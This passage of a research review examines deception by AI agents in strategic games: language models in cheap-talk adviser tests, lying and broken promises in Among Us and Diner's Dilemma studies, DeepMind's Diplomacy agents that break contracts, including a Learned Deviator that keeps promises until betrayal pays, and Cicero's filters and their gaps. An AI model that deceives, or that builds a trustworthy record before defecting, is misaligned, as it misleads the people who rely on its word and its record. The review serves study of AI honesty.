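The formula for the cuts is standard and probably appears in the models' training data, so the reasoning models may have recalled it. In a further experiment, their prompt specified two more intervals than could fit. At a bias of 0.12, for instance, it specified four when at most two fit. Gemini 3.5 Flash ignored the instruction and named an interval from the true equilibrium in 9% to 35% of its messages, while the other models did so in at most 2% of theirs. GPT-5.5 mostly sent labels such as "Interval 9", which matched the number it had been given. Its success with the correct number could therefore come from solving the game or from reproducing a known pattern.

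The reasoning models also identified what each player wanted. When asked for the client's ideal action and their own, they got both right in 41 of 45 trials. Yet without the hint, none of them used the equilibrium intervals at any level of bias. Hasani Balyani and colleagues conclude that these models could play strategically but were not inclined to.

### An error in reading the messages

The first analysis of the hint experiment reached the opposite conclusion. The original decoder took the first number in each message and fitted a straight line from that number to the state. This works when every message is a bare number. But with the hint, a model might send "Interval 7" in one message and "The state is in [0.51, 0.74]" in another. The decoder read these as 7 and 0.51 and put them on the same scale.

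At a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 stated the correct seven-interval equilibrium in 80% of its messages, but the decoder reported only two intervals and an information score of 0.17. Giving each type of message its own decoding rule raised the result to six intervals and a score of 0.54, close to the equilibrium's 0.53. The count of correct intervals doesn't depend on a decoder because it is taken directly from the text of each message.

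A different decoder failed on the ordinary messages because it used embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and couldn't recover the value of a string such as "0.0592" from them. It therefore scored almost complete revelation as close to babbling. A check at zero bias, where the models were reporting the exact state, exposed the problem.

### A client nobody could fool

The conclusion about inclination is harder to accept, because strategic vagueness would have increased the models' losses. The hint raised the sender's loss in 29 of the 32 combinations of model and bias. At a bias of 0.12, a sender loses 0.0144 by revealing everything to this decoder and 0.0496 by playing the equilibrium.

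The reason is that the researchers fitted the decoder to each model's own messages. If a model had added 0.24 to every state instead of 0.12, the decoder would have subtracted 0.24. This makes the model's position much like that of the adviser who commits to a rule in advance, for whom complete honesty is best. In the original game, an adviser gains by exaggerating more than her client expects, but the test had no client a model could exploit this way.

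However, the models weren't given this information. The prompts didn't specify how the receiver would interpret a message, and the models were never shown what their messages had earned. On the assumption that the client would believe any message, "0.62" was the most profitable one to send. The models' reports therefore fit two descriptions equally well, because the formula for exaggeration in an earlier section, b/(k + f), gives an overstatement of b both for an adviser with a lying cost of 1 whose clients are all sceptical and for an adviser with no lying cost whose clients are all trusting.

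Telling the models that the client always subtracts 0.12 would help distinguish these explanations. When the state is 0.50, an adviser with no lying cost would switch to "0.74", while one with a lying cost of 1 would still say "0.62". Hasani Balyani and colleagues accept that their results don't show what the models would do where vagueness is rewarded. The results are also weak evidence of honesty, since the models sent false or at best ambiguous figures even when the prompt asked them to be honest.

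### People in the same game

People also reveal more than the equilibrium allows. In *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (Cai and Wang, 2003), students at the University of California, Los Angeles played a version in which the state was 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 and the receiver chose a whole number from 1 to 9. The sender wanted the receiver's number to exceed the state by a bias that both players knew. Players changed partners every round and saw the true state afterwards.

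The table gives correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The predictions are for the most informative equilibrium.

| Bias | State and message: predicted | State and message: actual | State and action: predicted | State and action: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.21 |

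At a bias of 4, babbling is the only equilibrium, but the messages were still informative. When a sender said "1", the state was 1 in 61% of cases. Senders said "9" in 332 of 580 rounds, and the state averaged about 6 in those rounds, compared with 5 overall.

This extra information didn't make the receivers better off. They would have earned an average of 71.6 points per round by ignoring every message and choosing 5. They earned 65.8, because many of them trusted the messages too much. Senders earned 36.9 points, compared with 29.5 in equilibrium.

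Cai and Wang classified about three quarters of the participants into a few types. Some senders always told the truth, and some receivers always believed them. Other senders named the number they wanted the receiver to choose, which is the best reply to a receiver who believes them. Other receivers subtracted the bias, which is the best reply to those senders. The language models behaved much like the senders who named their preferred number. In this experiment, though, every message began "The number I received is", so an inflated number was clearly a lie.

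Thirty-one rounds of practice produced no clear move towards equilibrium. Communication may be less durable when advisers compete. In *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming* (Minozzi and Woon, 2016), two senders with privately known biases advised the same receiver and exaggerated more over time.

### Listeners who can be misled

Language models make plainly false claims in some games with a live listener. In *Verification Required*, Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026) had five models play both sides of job applications, insurance claims and used-car listings. The sender knew 12 or 24 facts and gained if the receiver overestimated some of them. The receiver could check half of the facts, but it had a limited number of checks and each one reduced its payoff. A sender caught in a false claim received a penalty.

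The researchers measured how far the senders' claims about uncheckable facts were from the truth, with 0 meaning complete accuracy. In the 12-fact version, Grok 4.1 Fast scored 0.38, GPT-5-mini 0.21 and GPT-4.1-mini 0.00. GPT-4.1-mini instead left out facts that made up about half of the total weight in its payoff.

Mahmud and colleagues then changed the rules for one pair, with Grok as the sender and GPT-5-mini as the receiver. When they removed all checks and made claims free, Grok's false claims increased sharply and GPT-5-mini's estimates got worse. Some of the increase may reflect Grok making more claims once they cost nothing. When the receiver could see the truth about any fact the sender mentioned, Grok mostly stopped making false claims and instead left out unfavourable facts.

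Unlike the decoder, GPT-5-mini had no record of Grok's past messages and their true states, so Grok could gain by misleading it. This may explain why Grok lied more freely than the models in the adviser test seemed to. But the two studies have no models in common, and their prompts differ in many other ways.

### An assigned role

A model may also deceive because its instructions assign it a role that requires deception. Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, ran 1,100 games of a text version of *Among Us*, with the language model Llama 3.2 as every player. Most players are crewmates with tasks to finish. The rest are impostors, who have to kill crewmates without being found out. After someone reports a body, the players talk and then vote on whom to eject.

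Another model, Gemini, labelled 91% of the deceptive remarks as equivocation, meaning vague or noncommittal language. It labelled only 2% as false statements, such as an impostor claiming to have been in the medical bay after killing someone in another room. Milkowski and Weninger suggest that safety training discourages outright lies but still allows ambiguity.

The low rate of false statements is less reassuring than it looks, because the players seldom stated facts. About 98% of all remarks were suggestions or instructions, such as a proposal to check a certain room next. Fewer than 2% of the impostors' remarks asserted that something was true. The reported share of equivocation may also be too high, since the list had no category for honest remarks and harmless vagueness could be counted as equivocation.

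No type of deception reliably predicted who won. Equivocation was more common in games with more ejections, and Milkowski and Weninger interpret this equivocation as a response to suspicion. But ejections follow meetings, so those games probably also contained more talk of every kind.

### Promises about one's own moves

*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* describes a sustainability game in which 20 agents run by GPT-5-mini built up industry and armies, drew on a shared environment, and could announce whom they would attack next turn. Their actions didn't match their announcements 44% of the time without permission to lie and 65% of the time with it. These rates are hard to interpret because a promise, unlike an adviser's report, can turn out false when the speaker changes course. Many of the mismatches were unfulfilled threats, perhaps because the target had grown stronger. With permission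 to lie, the agents made more evasive announcements, in which they named one target and then attacked another. They rarely attacked after promising peace, but the reported figure is a share of all announcements, so it doesn't show what share of peace promises they broke. Showing the agents how truthful their neighbours had been left the overall mismatch rate about the same.

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in six standard games and found that they departed from announced moves in 57% of cases. The researchers wrote the announcements, so the figure measures how often a model breaks a promise made in its name, not how often it makes a false promise itself.

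A follow-up, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), let groups of five agents make their own announcements over ten rounds. Each agent first wrote a private plan, then made a public announcement, then moved. The researchers counted a broken promise as planned if the agent's plan already differed from its announcement and the agent followed the plan. The plans are generated text and may not reflect what produced the move, but they help separate planned deception from a change of mind.

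One of the games was the Diner's Dilemma, in which friends split a restaurant bill equally and each is tempted to order an expensive meal. GPT-5.2 agents broke 97% of their promises, nearly always as planned, by announcing cheap meals and ordering expensive ones. Each earned a payoff of 2, when all could have had 3 by ordering cheaply. Llama-4-Maverick agents broke 98% of theirs by announcing expensive meals and ordering cheap ones, and earned almost 3 each. The rate of broken promises alone therefore doesn't show whether anyone gained at another's expense.

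The same model could behave very differently from one game to the next. Claude Opus 4.6 kept every promise in a game where the group's reward depends on whoever makes the least effort, but broke 62% in a game where one player has to volunteer to bear a cost for everyone. In the Diner's Dilemma, it broke every promise in the first round, only 6% in the second, after the agents had seen the results, and between 12% and 28% in later rounds. GPT-5.2's broken promises in the volunteering game were mostly unplanned, with fewer than 5% predicted in its private plan.

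When Shi and colleagues mixed different models in one group, some models treated announcements as commitments and others treated them as cheap talk. The resulting payoff differences appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten.

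## Diplomacy agents that can break agreements

The board game Diplomacy depends on promises players make about their own next moves. These promises are easier to check than an adviser's statements to a client, because the other players soon see the moves, while the client may never find out whether the adviser told the truth.

In Diplomacy, seven players command armies and fleets on a map of Europe divided into provinces. Some provinces are supply centres, and each player tries to own more than half of these. Before each round of moves the players negotiate, often in private, and then reveal their moves simultaneously. Their promises are not binding, so the negotiation is cheap talk.

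Diplomacy players negotiate because they need each other's help. *AI for the board game Diplomacy* (Bachrach and Kramár, 2022) gives the example of a red unit in Burgundy and a blue unit in Gascony that both try to enter Paris. They are equally strong, so neither gets in. If another red unit in Picardy supports the one in Burgundy, red takes Paris. Units can also support another player's units, so two players who coordinate can capture places that neither could capture alone. However, a partner may withhold the promised support or attack instead.

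*Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022) reports an early DeepMind result on artificial agents that can break such promises. These agents exchanged formal contracts, while Cicero, which the next section examines, negotiates in ordinary language.

### Contracts in place of conversation

The researchers started with a program that played Diplomacy without talking. It had learned by imitating human games and then through reinforcement learning. One of its neural networks gives the probability of each possible set of moves in a position, and another estimates each player's chance of winning. The researchers froze both networks and added procedures for negotiating contracts, each of which restricts the moves two players may make next turn.

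Under the Mutual Proposal protocol, the only contract players can propose is peace. Under this contract, neither player may move into a province that the other occupies, enter or hold a supply centre that the other owns, or help another unit to do so. The contract takes effect only if both players propose it. To decide whether to propose it, an agent samples possible moves for all seven players many times and averages its estimated chance of winning in the resulting positions. It then replaces any of its own or the other player's moves that would break the peace, and averages again. It proposes peace if the second average is higher.

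Under the Propose-Choose protocol, a contract specifies exact moves for every unit of both players. Each agent may offer one contract to each of the others, and then chooses one contract from all those it has offered or received. Two agents have a deal only if they choose the same contract. An agent that asks for too much is likely to lose its partner to a better offer.

The agents therefore look for contracts that are good for both sides. They score each one by the Nash bargaining solution, which multiplies the two players' gains over what they could expect without the deal. Suppose player A would otherwise have a 20% chance of winning and player B a 10% chance:

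| Contract | A's chance | B's chance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 26% | 11% | 6 × 1 = 6 |
| Y | 23% | 13% | 3 × 3 = 9 |

Y scores higher, although A would prefer X. If B could reach 12% through a deal with someone else, X would be worse for B than no deal and Y's score would fall to 3 × 1 = 3. The agents estimate these outside options by simulating negotiations between every pair of players.

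At first the researchers made contracts binding and tested negotiating agents against silent ones that chose moves the same way. The negotiators won up to 2.49 times as often as the silent agents with exact-move contracts, and up to 56% more often with peace contracts. The advantage grew with the number of negotiators in the game, because each one had more possible partners.

### Agents that break contracts

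The researchers next let agents break their contracts. They built two kinds of "deviator", which negotiate exactly like the other agents but choose their moves differently.

A Simple Deviator chooses its moves as if it had made no contract, so it breaks the contract whenever those moves conflict with it. A Conditional Deviator assumes that its partner will keep the contract, estimates its own best moves on that basis, and compares them with the best moves the contract allows. It breaks the contract if doing so has even a slightly higher estimated value.

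Kramár and colleagues report that even deviators with simple algorithms won almost three times as often as agents that always kept their contracts. In their detailed results, it was the Conditional Deviator that had an advantage of that size, winning two or three times as often. The Simple Deviator's advantage was smaller but still significant.

Neither kind of deviator lies under the definition of lying used so far, because neither has a plan to break the contract when it proposes one. When an agent proposes a contract, it estimates the contract's value as though both sides will keep it. It decides whether to break the contract only afterwards, in a separate step. A test that only compared an agent's promise with its plan at the time of the promise would therefore find nothing wrong with either deviator, even though the partner loses just as much as if the agent had lied.

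### Agents that retaliate

The researchers then built two kinds of agent that respond to a broken contract. Both keep their own contracts and treat a partner normally until that partner breaks a contract with them.

A Binary Negotiator makes no further deals with that partner for the rest of the game. A Sanctioning Agent goes further and tries to make the partner lose. In place of its own chance of winning, it maximises

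(its own chance) − α × (the deviator's chance),

where α sets how much it cares about punishment. The researchers used α = 1. Suppose one set of moves would leave the agent with a 20% chance and the deviator with 25%, and another would leave them with 17% and 15%. An ordinary agent would choose the moves that give it 20%. A Sanctioning Agent would choose the others, because 17 − 15 is more than 20 − 25. It gives up 3 percentage points of its own chance to take 10 from the deviator.

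Kramár and colleagues tested these agents against Conditional Deviators in every mix from one deviator to six. Binary Negotiators greatly reduced the deviators' advantage, though deviators could still win more often when few Binary Negotiators were playing. Sanctioning Agents were a stronger defence, and once they outnumbered the deviators, each deviator won much less often than each Sanctioning Agent.

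Conditional Deviators are easy to punish because they break contracts for tiny gains and so make enemies early in the game. A more patient agent could wait to break a contract until it had more to gain.

### Waiting for the right moment

The Learned Deviator keeps its contracts until the immediate gain from breaking one exceeds a threshold and the other players' ability to retaliate is below a second threshold. From then on, it behaves like a Conditional Deviator.

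It measures the ability to retaliate by taking its strongest contract partner's chance of winning and the combined chance of everyone else, and using whichever is lower. Suppose the deviator would have a 50% chance of winning after the breach:

| Strongest partner | Everyone else | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 42% | 8% |
| 42% | 8% | 8% |
| 25% | 25% | 25% |

A partner at 8% can do the deviator little harm. A partner at 42% is dangerous, but it is the deviator's only serious rival and would probably attack anyway, so provoking it adds little risk. With a partner at 25%, retaliation could do the deviator serious harm.

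The researchers tried many pairs of thresholds for a single Learned Deviator against six Sanctioning Agents, playing more than 40,000 games with each pair. These were the results with the best thresholds:

| | Peace contracts | Exact-move contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Wins compared with a Sanctioning Agent | 1.7% more | 1.0% more |
| Average turn of the first breach | 82 | 93 |
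| Average length of games with a breach | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| Games won after a breach | 53.1% | 52.6% |

The edge is very small. If every game has one winner, 1.7% more wins means winning about 14.5% of games while each opponent wins 14.3%. Some of it may be luck, since with 40,000 games that each end in a win or loss, the margin of error on that 1.7% would be almost 3%.

The deviator won more than half of the games in which it broke a contract, but this doesn't show that the breaches caused the wins. It waits to break a contract until its opponents can do little to hurt it, so it was probably already ahead in many of those games.

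Kramár and colleagues describe communication in these games as almost entirely truthful, which is correct as a count of contracts. The few breaches come when the gain is large and the partner can't respond, so a partner who relied on the 99.8% figure would be most wrong about the most important contracts. Human players also sometimes keep their promises until one crucial betrayal late in the game.

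A population of Sanctioning Agents is also not completely stable, because each agent could do slightly better by becoming a Learned Deviator. Punishing also sets the punisher back, by 3 percentage points in the earlier example, and it benefits players who took no part in it. If agents kept learning, some might stop punishing, and everyone would then gain more from breaking contracts. Kramár and colleagues therefore call the population a near-equilibrium. They suggest that agents might stay honest if they played many games against the same opponents or knew one another's reputations.

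### What one lie costs

The economics of repeated games explains why both suggestions might help. Suppose the same situation comes up again and again, and listeners trust a speaker until they catch a lie and never believe it again. The speaker values a payoff in the next round at δ times the same payoff now. This discount factor, δ, is between 0 and 1, and it can also stand for the chance that there will be another round. Honesty is then an equilibrium if

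gain from one lie ≤ [δ / (1 − δ)] × (payoff per round with trust − payoff per round without it).

The fraction δ/(1 − δ) equals δ + δ² + δ³ + …, which is today's value of receiving 1 in every future round.

The seller from the first section, who earns 6 from each sale, averages 3 per round if she reports honestly and buyers trust her, and nothing if they don't. Suppose buyers discover an item's quality after buying it and share what they learn. Calling a bad item "good" earns her 6 now and costs her 3 in every later round, so she is honest if

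6 ≤ 3δ / (1 − δ),

which holds when δ is at least 2/3. At δ = 0.9, her future trade is worth 27 and a lie would be foolish. At δ = 0.5, it is worth only 3, so she lies, and buyers who know this don't trust her in the first place.

Buyers don't always have to punish her forever. At δ = 0.9, she loses 2.7 + 2.43 + 2.19 = 7.32 from three rounds without trade, more than she gains by lying. In *The Economics of Trust and Reputation*, Cabral (2005) shows why a shorter punishment can be better. Good products sometimes break too, so buyers will occasionally punish a seller who did nothing wrong. If they boycotted sellers permanently after every breakdown, no honest seller would survive. They should boycott just long enough to make cheating unprofitable.

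Punishment also fails if the seller can cheat, disappear and return under a new name. Cabral proposes making a new name expensive. For example, buyers might trust only sellers who have first spent a large sum on advertising. The advertisements needn't contain any information, because their only purpose is to make starting again costly.

Trust is also harder to sustain when the temptation to break it varies. In Cabral's example, a borrower could run away with a loan. Trust holds only if the borrower would repay even in the worst period, when honest investment earns least, however good the average period is. The Learned Deviator exploits the same weakness. It waits for a turn when the gain from a breach is unusually high and the harm from lost trust is unusually low, so its two thresholds correspond roughly to the two sides of the inequality.

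### Credibility that runs out

The inequality assumes there is always a reasonable chance of another round. In a known last round, the seller has no future trade to protect, so she lies about a bad item. Buyers expect this and ignore her in that round whatever she did before, so she has no trust to lose in the second-to-last round and lies then too. The same argument applies to each earlier round, so trust never begins.

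Kreps and Wilson's *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982) showed that a little uncertainty can prevent this collapse. In their model, a firm that would like to be thought tough faces a finite sequence of encounters, and a reputation becomes valuable once others are slightly unsure about the firm's payoffs. Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) applied a similar idea to someone whose motives the listener doesn't know. Such a person becomes credible by consistently providing accurate and valuable information, and may later profit by exploiting that credibility.

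The seller's case shows how this can happen. Suppose there are ten rounds and δ is 0.9. Buyers think there is a 40% chance that she never lies and a 60% chance that she cares only about money. In the last round, a seller who cares only about money calls every item "good". A buyer who hears "good" is still 62.5% sure that the item is good, because the seller might be one who never lies. That is above the 60% he needs, so he buys.

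Now suppose she has a bad item in an earlier round, and that one lie would reveal what she is:

| Rounds left after this one | Value of lying now | Value of honesty now | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0 | Lies |
| 1 | 6 | 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 | Lies |
| 2 | 6 | 0.9 × 8.7 = 7.83 | Tells the truth |

The 8.7 is what she expects to earn from the last two rounds if buyers still trust her. The first of those rounds is equally likely to bring her a good item, which earns her 6 now and 5.4 later, or a bad one, which earns her 6 and ends her credibility. Honesty is worth even more with more than two rounds left. So she behaves like an honest seller for the first eight rounds, then lies about the first bad item she gets.

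Buyers cannot predict from the seller's first eight rounds how she will behave in the ninth. Anyone who judges an agent by its record has the same problem if the agent can tell when that record is about to lose its value. The Learned Deviator also first broke an agreement late, about four fifths of the way through the game, even though Diplomacy has no fixed last turn and the researchers had tuned the agent's thresholds only to win.

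A reputation for keeping promises can also fail to develop. In *A Reputation for Honesty*, Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2020) study a firm that announces the quality it will deliver. Later customers see only whether it kept its word, much as the agents in Diplomacy distinguish kept contracts from broken ones. An honest firm can choose what to promise but must deliver it.

Suppose customers believe that only a dishonest firm would promise high quality. An honest firm then has no reason to make that promise. It promises low quality and delivers it, so customers never have reason to change their minds. Fudenberg and colleagues show that slight uncertainty about what the firm can deliver solves this problem. If there is always a small chance that it can deliver only high quality, even an honest firm must sometimes promise it, so the promise no longer signals dishonesty. A patient firm can then keep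 its promises until customers believe them, and in every equilibrium it earns almost as much as it would if customers had believed them from the start.

### What listeners can observe

Everyone in Diplomacy sees every move, so an agent knows immediately when a partner has broken a contract. Most listeners have a less complete record of whether a sender has been honest. Best and Quigley (2017), in *Persuasion for the Long Run*, ask how much a sender can achieve when its only reason for honesty is that future receivers may stop believing it.

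In their example, a third of a seller's goods are high quality, and customers buy if they are at least 50% sure that a good is high quality. The seller earns 1 per sale. If he could commit in advance, like the prosecutor, he would recommend every high-quality good and half of the others, and sell two thirds of the time. If he reported honestly, he would sell one third of the time.

Repeated sales can support honesty here, but they can't let him gain from the partly dishonest rule. To stop him from recommending every low-quality good, customers have to punish each lie by at least as much as he gains from it. The lies the rule allows therefore bring him no net gain, and his average payoff remains 1/3. If only 80% of reviews are accurate, his average payoff falls to 1/4, because customers sometimes punish him for a bad review he didn't deserve.

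Best and Quigley prove that a patient sender can match the payoff from commitment only if receivers learn the truth without error and the sender's best rule never randomizes between messages in the same state. The fund adviser's rule of complete honesty meets the second condition, but the prosecutor's rule doesn't. Repetition is therefore a good substitute for commitment mainly when the committed sender would have been honest.

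A less detailed record can remove this limit. Best and Quigley describe a rating service that shows customers only "good" or "bad". Once a seller has had a good rating for a long period, the service tests his reports against the facts. If he fails, it gives him a bad rating for a fixed time, during which customers ignore him. Customers don't know when the next test is due, so they can judge only his average behaviour. The seller can lie about half of his low-quality goods, pass nearly every test and sell almost two thirds of the time. The published version of *Persuasion for the long run* (2024) extends the result to any equilibrium that the sender prefers to ordinary cheap talk. Customers gain nothing from the rule that the seller likes best, just as the judge gained nothing from the prosecutor's.

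Summaries can still reduce exaggeration in practice. In 2002, a self-regulating body in the American securities industry required brokerages to publish the distribution of their recommendations. According to studies that Best and Quigley cite, "Buy" recommendations fell from 60% to 42% of the total, and stock prices responded more strongly to those that remained.

Records can also miss lies. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Arcaklioglu and Eksin, 2026) models a refurbished-phone seller who has a public honesty score. The score rises when the seller admits that a phone is poor and falls when a buyer catches a lie, but it doesn't change when a lie goes unnoticed. Suppose the seller lies about half of the poor phones and buyers catch a quarter of those lies. Out of 100 poor phones, the record contains 50 honest reports and 12.5 lies, so the score settles around 80% even though the seller is honest about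 only 50% of the poor phones.

Buyers who take the score at face value give the seller a reason to maintain it. If buyers instead know how many lies go unnoticed, they can correct for them, so the seller gains nothing from managing the score and does best by either always being honest or always lying, depending on the case. Unlike the seller who saves her lies for the last two rounds, this seller usually has no reason to build trust and then exploit it. Arcaklioglu and Eksin prove that when the score moves slowly, no such cycle earns more than holding the score at one well-chosen level. In their simulations, cycles did earn more when demand was seasonal.

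In the most difficult case, the receiver never learns the truth and the sender never sees what the receiver does. Jain (2026), in *Dynamic Cheap Talk Without Feedback*, shows that repetition can still help, because the receiver can count messages. Suppose the judge from the earlier section hears a long series of cases and never finds out who was guilty. She can accept only 60 reports of "guilty" in every 100 cases and treat any beyond that as "innocent". Lin and Liu assumed that the sender had to keep his message frequencies fixed, but here the judge's quota forces him to. As in their model, the prosecutor keeps his preferred rule and his 60% conviction rate.

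The result depends on what counts as an equilibrium. Jain allows players to fall very slightly short of their best payoff and doesn't require every response to be optimal when it is made. Kuvalekar, Lipnowski and Ramos did require this in a similar game, with a new and unrelated state in each round, and found that repetition gave a sender like the prosecutor no advantage over a single round of cheap talk.

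## Cicero, a planner that speaks through a model trained with a lie filter

Meta's Cicero also plays Diplomacy, but it negotiates with people in ordinary English. Its builders, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, describe it in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) as "largely honest and helpful" to the players it talks to. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) calls it "an expert liar". Both descriptions have some support, because Meta made Cicero's messages follow its plans but left it free to change those plans.

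### From the board to a message

Cicero produces a message in five steps:

1. A model of human play reads the board and the conversation so far, and predicts what each player will probably do. These predictions are the anchor policy.
2. A planner adjusts the predictions by estimating which moves would serve each player best, and then chooses a move for Cicero.
3. Cicero pairs its own move with a move for the listener. This pair is the intent.
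4. The dialogue model writes candidate messages that fit the intent.
5. Filters discard some of the candidates, and Cicero sends one of the rest.

A "move" here means a complete set of orders for one player's units. For example, if the intent is for Cicero to enter Bulgaria with the listener's support, the dialogue model might write "Could you support me into BUL in return?"

Meta used reinforcement learning only for the planner. Copies of the program played one another without talking, and a model learned from these games to estimate the value of each position. The dialogue model learned by imitation from games people played on webDiplomacy.net.

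### Where the lie filter acted

The dialogue model had to learn which words go with which plans. The recorded games contain messages and the moves that followed, but not what the players were planning when they wrote. The moves don't reliably reveal those plans, because a player may have lied or changed their mind after a later message.

Suppose England writes to France, "I'll support you into Holland", and then attacks Belgium, which France holds. Labelling this message with England's actual move would have taught the dialogue model to promise support when planning an attack, so the researchers used a separate labelling model to predict the moves each message implied. They cut off the conversation just after the message and added an invented exchange in which both players say they have entered their orders. The labelling model then predicted moves as if the two had just reached an agreement.

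The labelling model was also trained on human games, so it could have learned that promises of support sometimes come before attacks. The researchers used the lie filter to reduce this problem, as the paper's supplement describes (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022). After each turn, an early dialogue model estimated how likely each player was to send another an accusation such as "you lied to me last turn". Such accusations are more likely when someone's moves don't match their words. The researchers added up the probabilities of several accusations for each pair of players and used the highest total as the turn's lie score. They then removed the 5% of turns with the highest scores and trained the labelling model on the rest.

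To test the labels, the researchers read 194 messages and wrote down the orders each one implied. The labelling model's predictions included these orders 97% of the time, up from 93% before they added the filter, a gain of about eight messages. The supplement doesn't report separate results for lies.

The dialogue model itself trained on all 12.9 million messages except 20,563 that the researchers set aside for validation. It is therefore wrong to say, as popular accounts of Cicero often do, that it learned to talk only from honest players. Park and colleagues write that Meta trained Cicero on a "truthful" subset of the data, but this was true only of the labelling model. England's lie could stay in the dialogue data with a new label:

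| Source of the label | Label on "I'll support you into Holland" | Lesson for the dialogue model |
|---|---|---|
| England's actual move | Attack Belgium | Promise support when planning to attack |
| The labelling model | Support France into Holland | Promise support when planning to give it |

The labels cover only the moves of the speaker and the listener. A player might also lie about what a third player said, or about why a reply came late. The labels don't correct such lies, so the dialogue model could learn them.

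Good labels also don't make the dialogue model honest by themselves, because they train it to express whatever plan it receives. If the planner supplied a decoy plan, the dialogue model would describe it just as convincingly, and better labels would make the deception more precise.

### Why Cicero receives its real plan

Cicero's planner gives the dialogue model only the move it currently intends to play, with no decoys. Bakhtin and colleagues write that this "maximizes Cicero's honesty and its ability to coordinate". They also note that if Cicero plans to attack a province, the dialogue model may reveal the attack to the player who owns it. A second problem with hostile plans is that people seldom announce their attacks to the victim, so the dialogue model had few examples to learn from.

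Two expert players checked Cicero's messages against its planned moves in 126 situations they had chosen as interesting. They judged 93% of the messages consistent with the plan when the model received it as input, compared with 83% for a version that saw the board but not the plan.

A further filter looks for messages that contradict Cicero's plan. It estimates the probability of the planned move before and after a candidate message, and discards the message if the probability falls by more than 0.005. In a test on an early version, 20 of 1,013 messages contradicted the plan. The filter caught 65% of these and also discarded 24% of the other messages. At those rates, about 9 in every 1,000 messages that passed would still contradict the plan.

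The filter may be weakest where deception matters most. If the 0.005 limit applies to the simple difference between the two probabilities, as the supplement suggests, the filter can't catch a message that conceals an attack that already looked less than 0.5% likely.

### What a true plan leaves open

**Changing plans.** Cicero recomputes its intent every time it sends or receives a message, and at the end of the turn it plays the latest one. In one example from the paper, Cicero is playing France and has proposed a truce to England. It plans to withdraw its fleet if England agrees, and to attack Edinburgh if England replies that it can't trust France. An agent that couldn't adjust like this would be easy to exploit. But Cicero has no procedure for correcting a promise it made to another player after its plan changes.

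The plan behind a message can even be out of date when Cicero sends it. To keep up with five-minute negotiations, Meta used a separate machine for each conversation. A message from Germany didn't interrupt the machine writing to England, so England could receive a message based on a plan Cicero had already dropped.

Cicero's promises about later turns are less closely tied to the planner, which chooses moves only for the current turn. A model that imitates people fills in the later moves in the intent, so a message like "I'll help you next year" doesn't reflect a decision by the planner.

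An intent also contains a move for Cicero to suggest to the listener. Cicero considers moves that the listener might plausibly make and that people would plausibly discuss, and picks the one that gives Cicero the highest expected score.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Cicero plans to enter Kiel, and that its expected score is 0.20 if Germany keeps its army there and 0.24 if Germany sends the army to Denmark. Cicero would therefore suggest Denmark, perhaps by saying truthfully that Denmark is undefended. This suggestion is deceptive by Sobel's test because a message about Kiel would have given Germany more accurate beliefs.

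Cicero's value filter compares eight candidate messages by predicting how the listener would respond to each and estimating Cicero's score if it then plays its planned move. The filter acts only when the highest and lowest estimates differ by at least 0.007 of a game's total score, or by a factor of at least 1.1. It then drops the three candidates with the lowest estimates, and Cicero picks at random from the other five. Meta set these thresholds so that the filter would act about 15% of the time.

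The estimates assume that the listener doesn't know Cicero's planned move, so a message that gives away an attack tends to score badly. Meta added the filter to stop such leaks. The result resembles the behavior of Milgrom's furnace salesman, who chooses which true facts to show the customer. The same pattern appears without this filter in another published example, where Cicero, playing England, plans to take Norway and move against Russia in the Barents Sea. It tells Germany about both moves but asks Russia only about putting an army in Norway.

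The value filter can also favour false messages. The dialogue model may produce some candidates, out of the eight, that contradict the plan by mistake, and the filter is more likely to keep one that would raise Cicero's expected score than one that would lower it. The mismatch filter misses about a third of messages that contradict the plan, so a mistaken message can reach the listener partly because it would raise Cicero's score.

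Cicero can also send no message. A separate model imitates human habits to determine whether Cicero writes to each player, and it doesn't take the current intent as input.

### The price of a broken promise

When Cicero chooses its own move, the planner picks the one with the highest value of

estimated score + 0.003 × ln(probability of the move under the anchor policy).

The score is a share of the game's total, so it runs from 0 to 1 and averages 1/7, or 0.143, across the seven players. The second term favours moves that people would probably make after the same conversation. Since people often do what they said they would, this term usually penalises breaking a promise.

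Suppose Cicero has promised to support an ally. The anchor policy gives the promised move a probability of 0.9 and a betrayal a probability of 0.01. These probabilities are only illustrative. The price of the betrayal is

0.003 × (ln 0.9 − ln 0.01) = 0.003 × 4.50 = 0.0135,

or about 9% of an average score. Cicero keeps the promise if betrayal would raise its estimated score by less than this, and breaks it if betrayal would raise the score by more.

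The price rises slowly as the betrayal becomes less likely:

| Probability of the betrayal | Price | Share of an average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0066 | 5% |
| 0.01 | 0.0135 | 9% |
| 0.001 | 0.0204 | 14% |

Comparing these amounts with the value of a supply centre shows how small they are. In Cicero's games, each player's score was proportional to the square of the number of centres held at the end. If the players were on course to finish with 8, 8, 6, 5, 4, 3 and 0 centres, and Cicero was one of the two with 8, its score would be 0.299. Taking one centre from the other leader would raise it to 0.375. A betrayal that made this outcome 18 percentage points more likely would offset a loss of 0.0135.

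This comparison may never include very unlikely betrayals, because the planner evaluates only 35 moves per player and favors those that the anchor policy rates as likely.

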